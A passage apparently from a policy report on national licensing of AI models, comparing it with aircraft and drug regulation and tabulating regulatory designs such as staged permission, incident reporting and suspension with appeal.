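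Strict rules might push developers abroad, but developers would gain less by moving if the licence covered every model on sale in the country, wherever it was trained. Airbus, for example, can't avoid American rules by building its aircraft in France. Strict standards can also spread. According to Carpenter and Ezell, European drug regulation used to be looser than American regulation and moved towards it. But an unsafe drug mainly harms the people who take it, while someone can use a model from one country to attack computers in another. Agreement between governments therefore matters more for AI than for medicines, and national licensing will work less well without it.

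### Which procedures fit

| Design | What it needs first | Fit for AI |
|---|---|---|
| One approval before release | Tests that predict later behaviour | Poor on its own |
| Computing threshold | A stable link between computing and danger | Useful as a warning, poor as a definition |
| Permission in stages | Authority over internal use, and permissions that expire | Good |
| Approval of major changes | A definition based on what the model can do | Good for models on the developer's servers |
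| Delegated testing | Detailed standards, repeat checks and protected contact with the regulator | Fair for routine tests, poor for new hazards |
| Resident examiners | Full access and enough qualified people | Good, but limited by staff |
| Incident reporting | Records that developers must keep and search | Good |
| Separate investigator | Access to logs, staff and the exact model version | Good |
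| Suspension with appeal | A fault that officials have reproduced, and control over running copies | Good for closed models, poor for downloadable ones |
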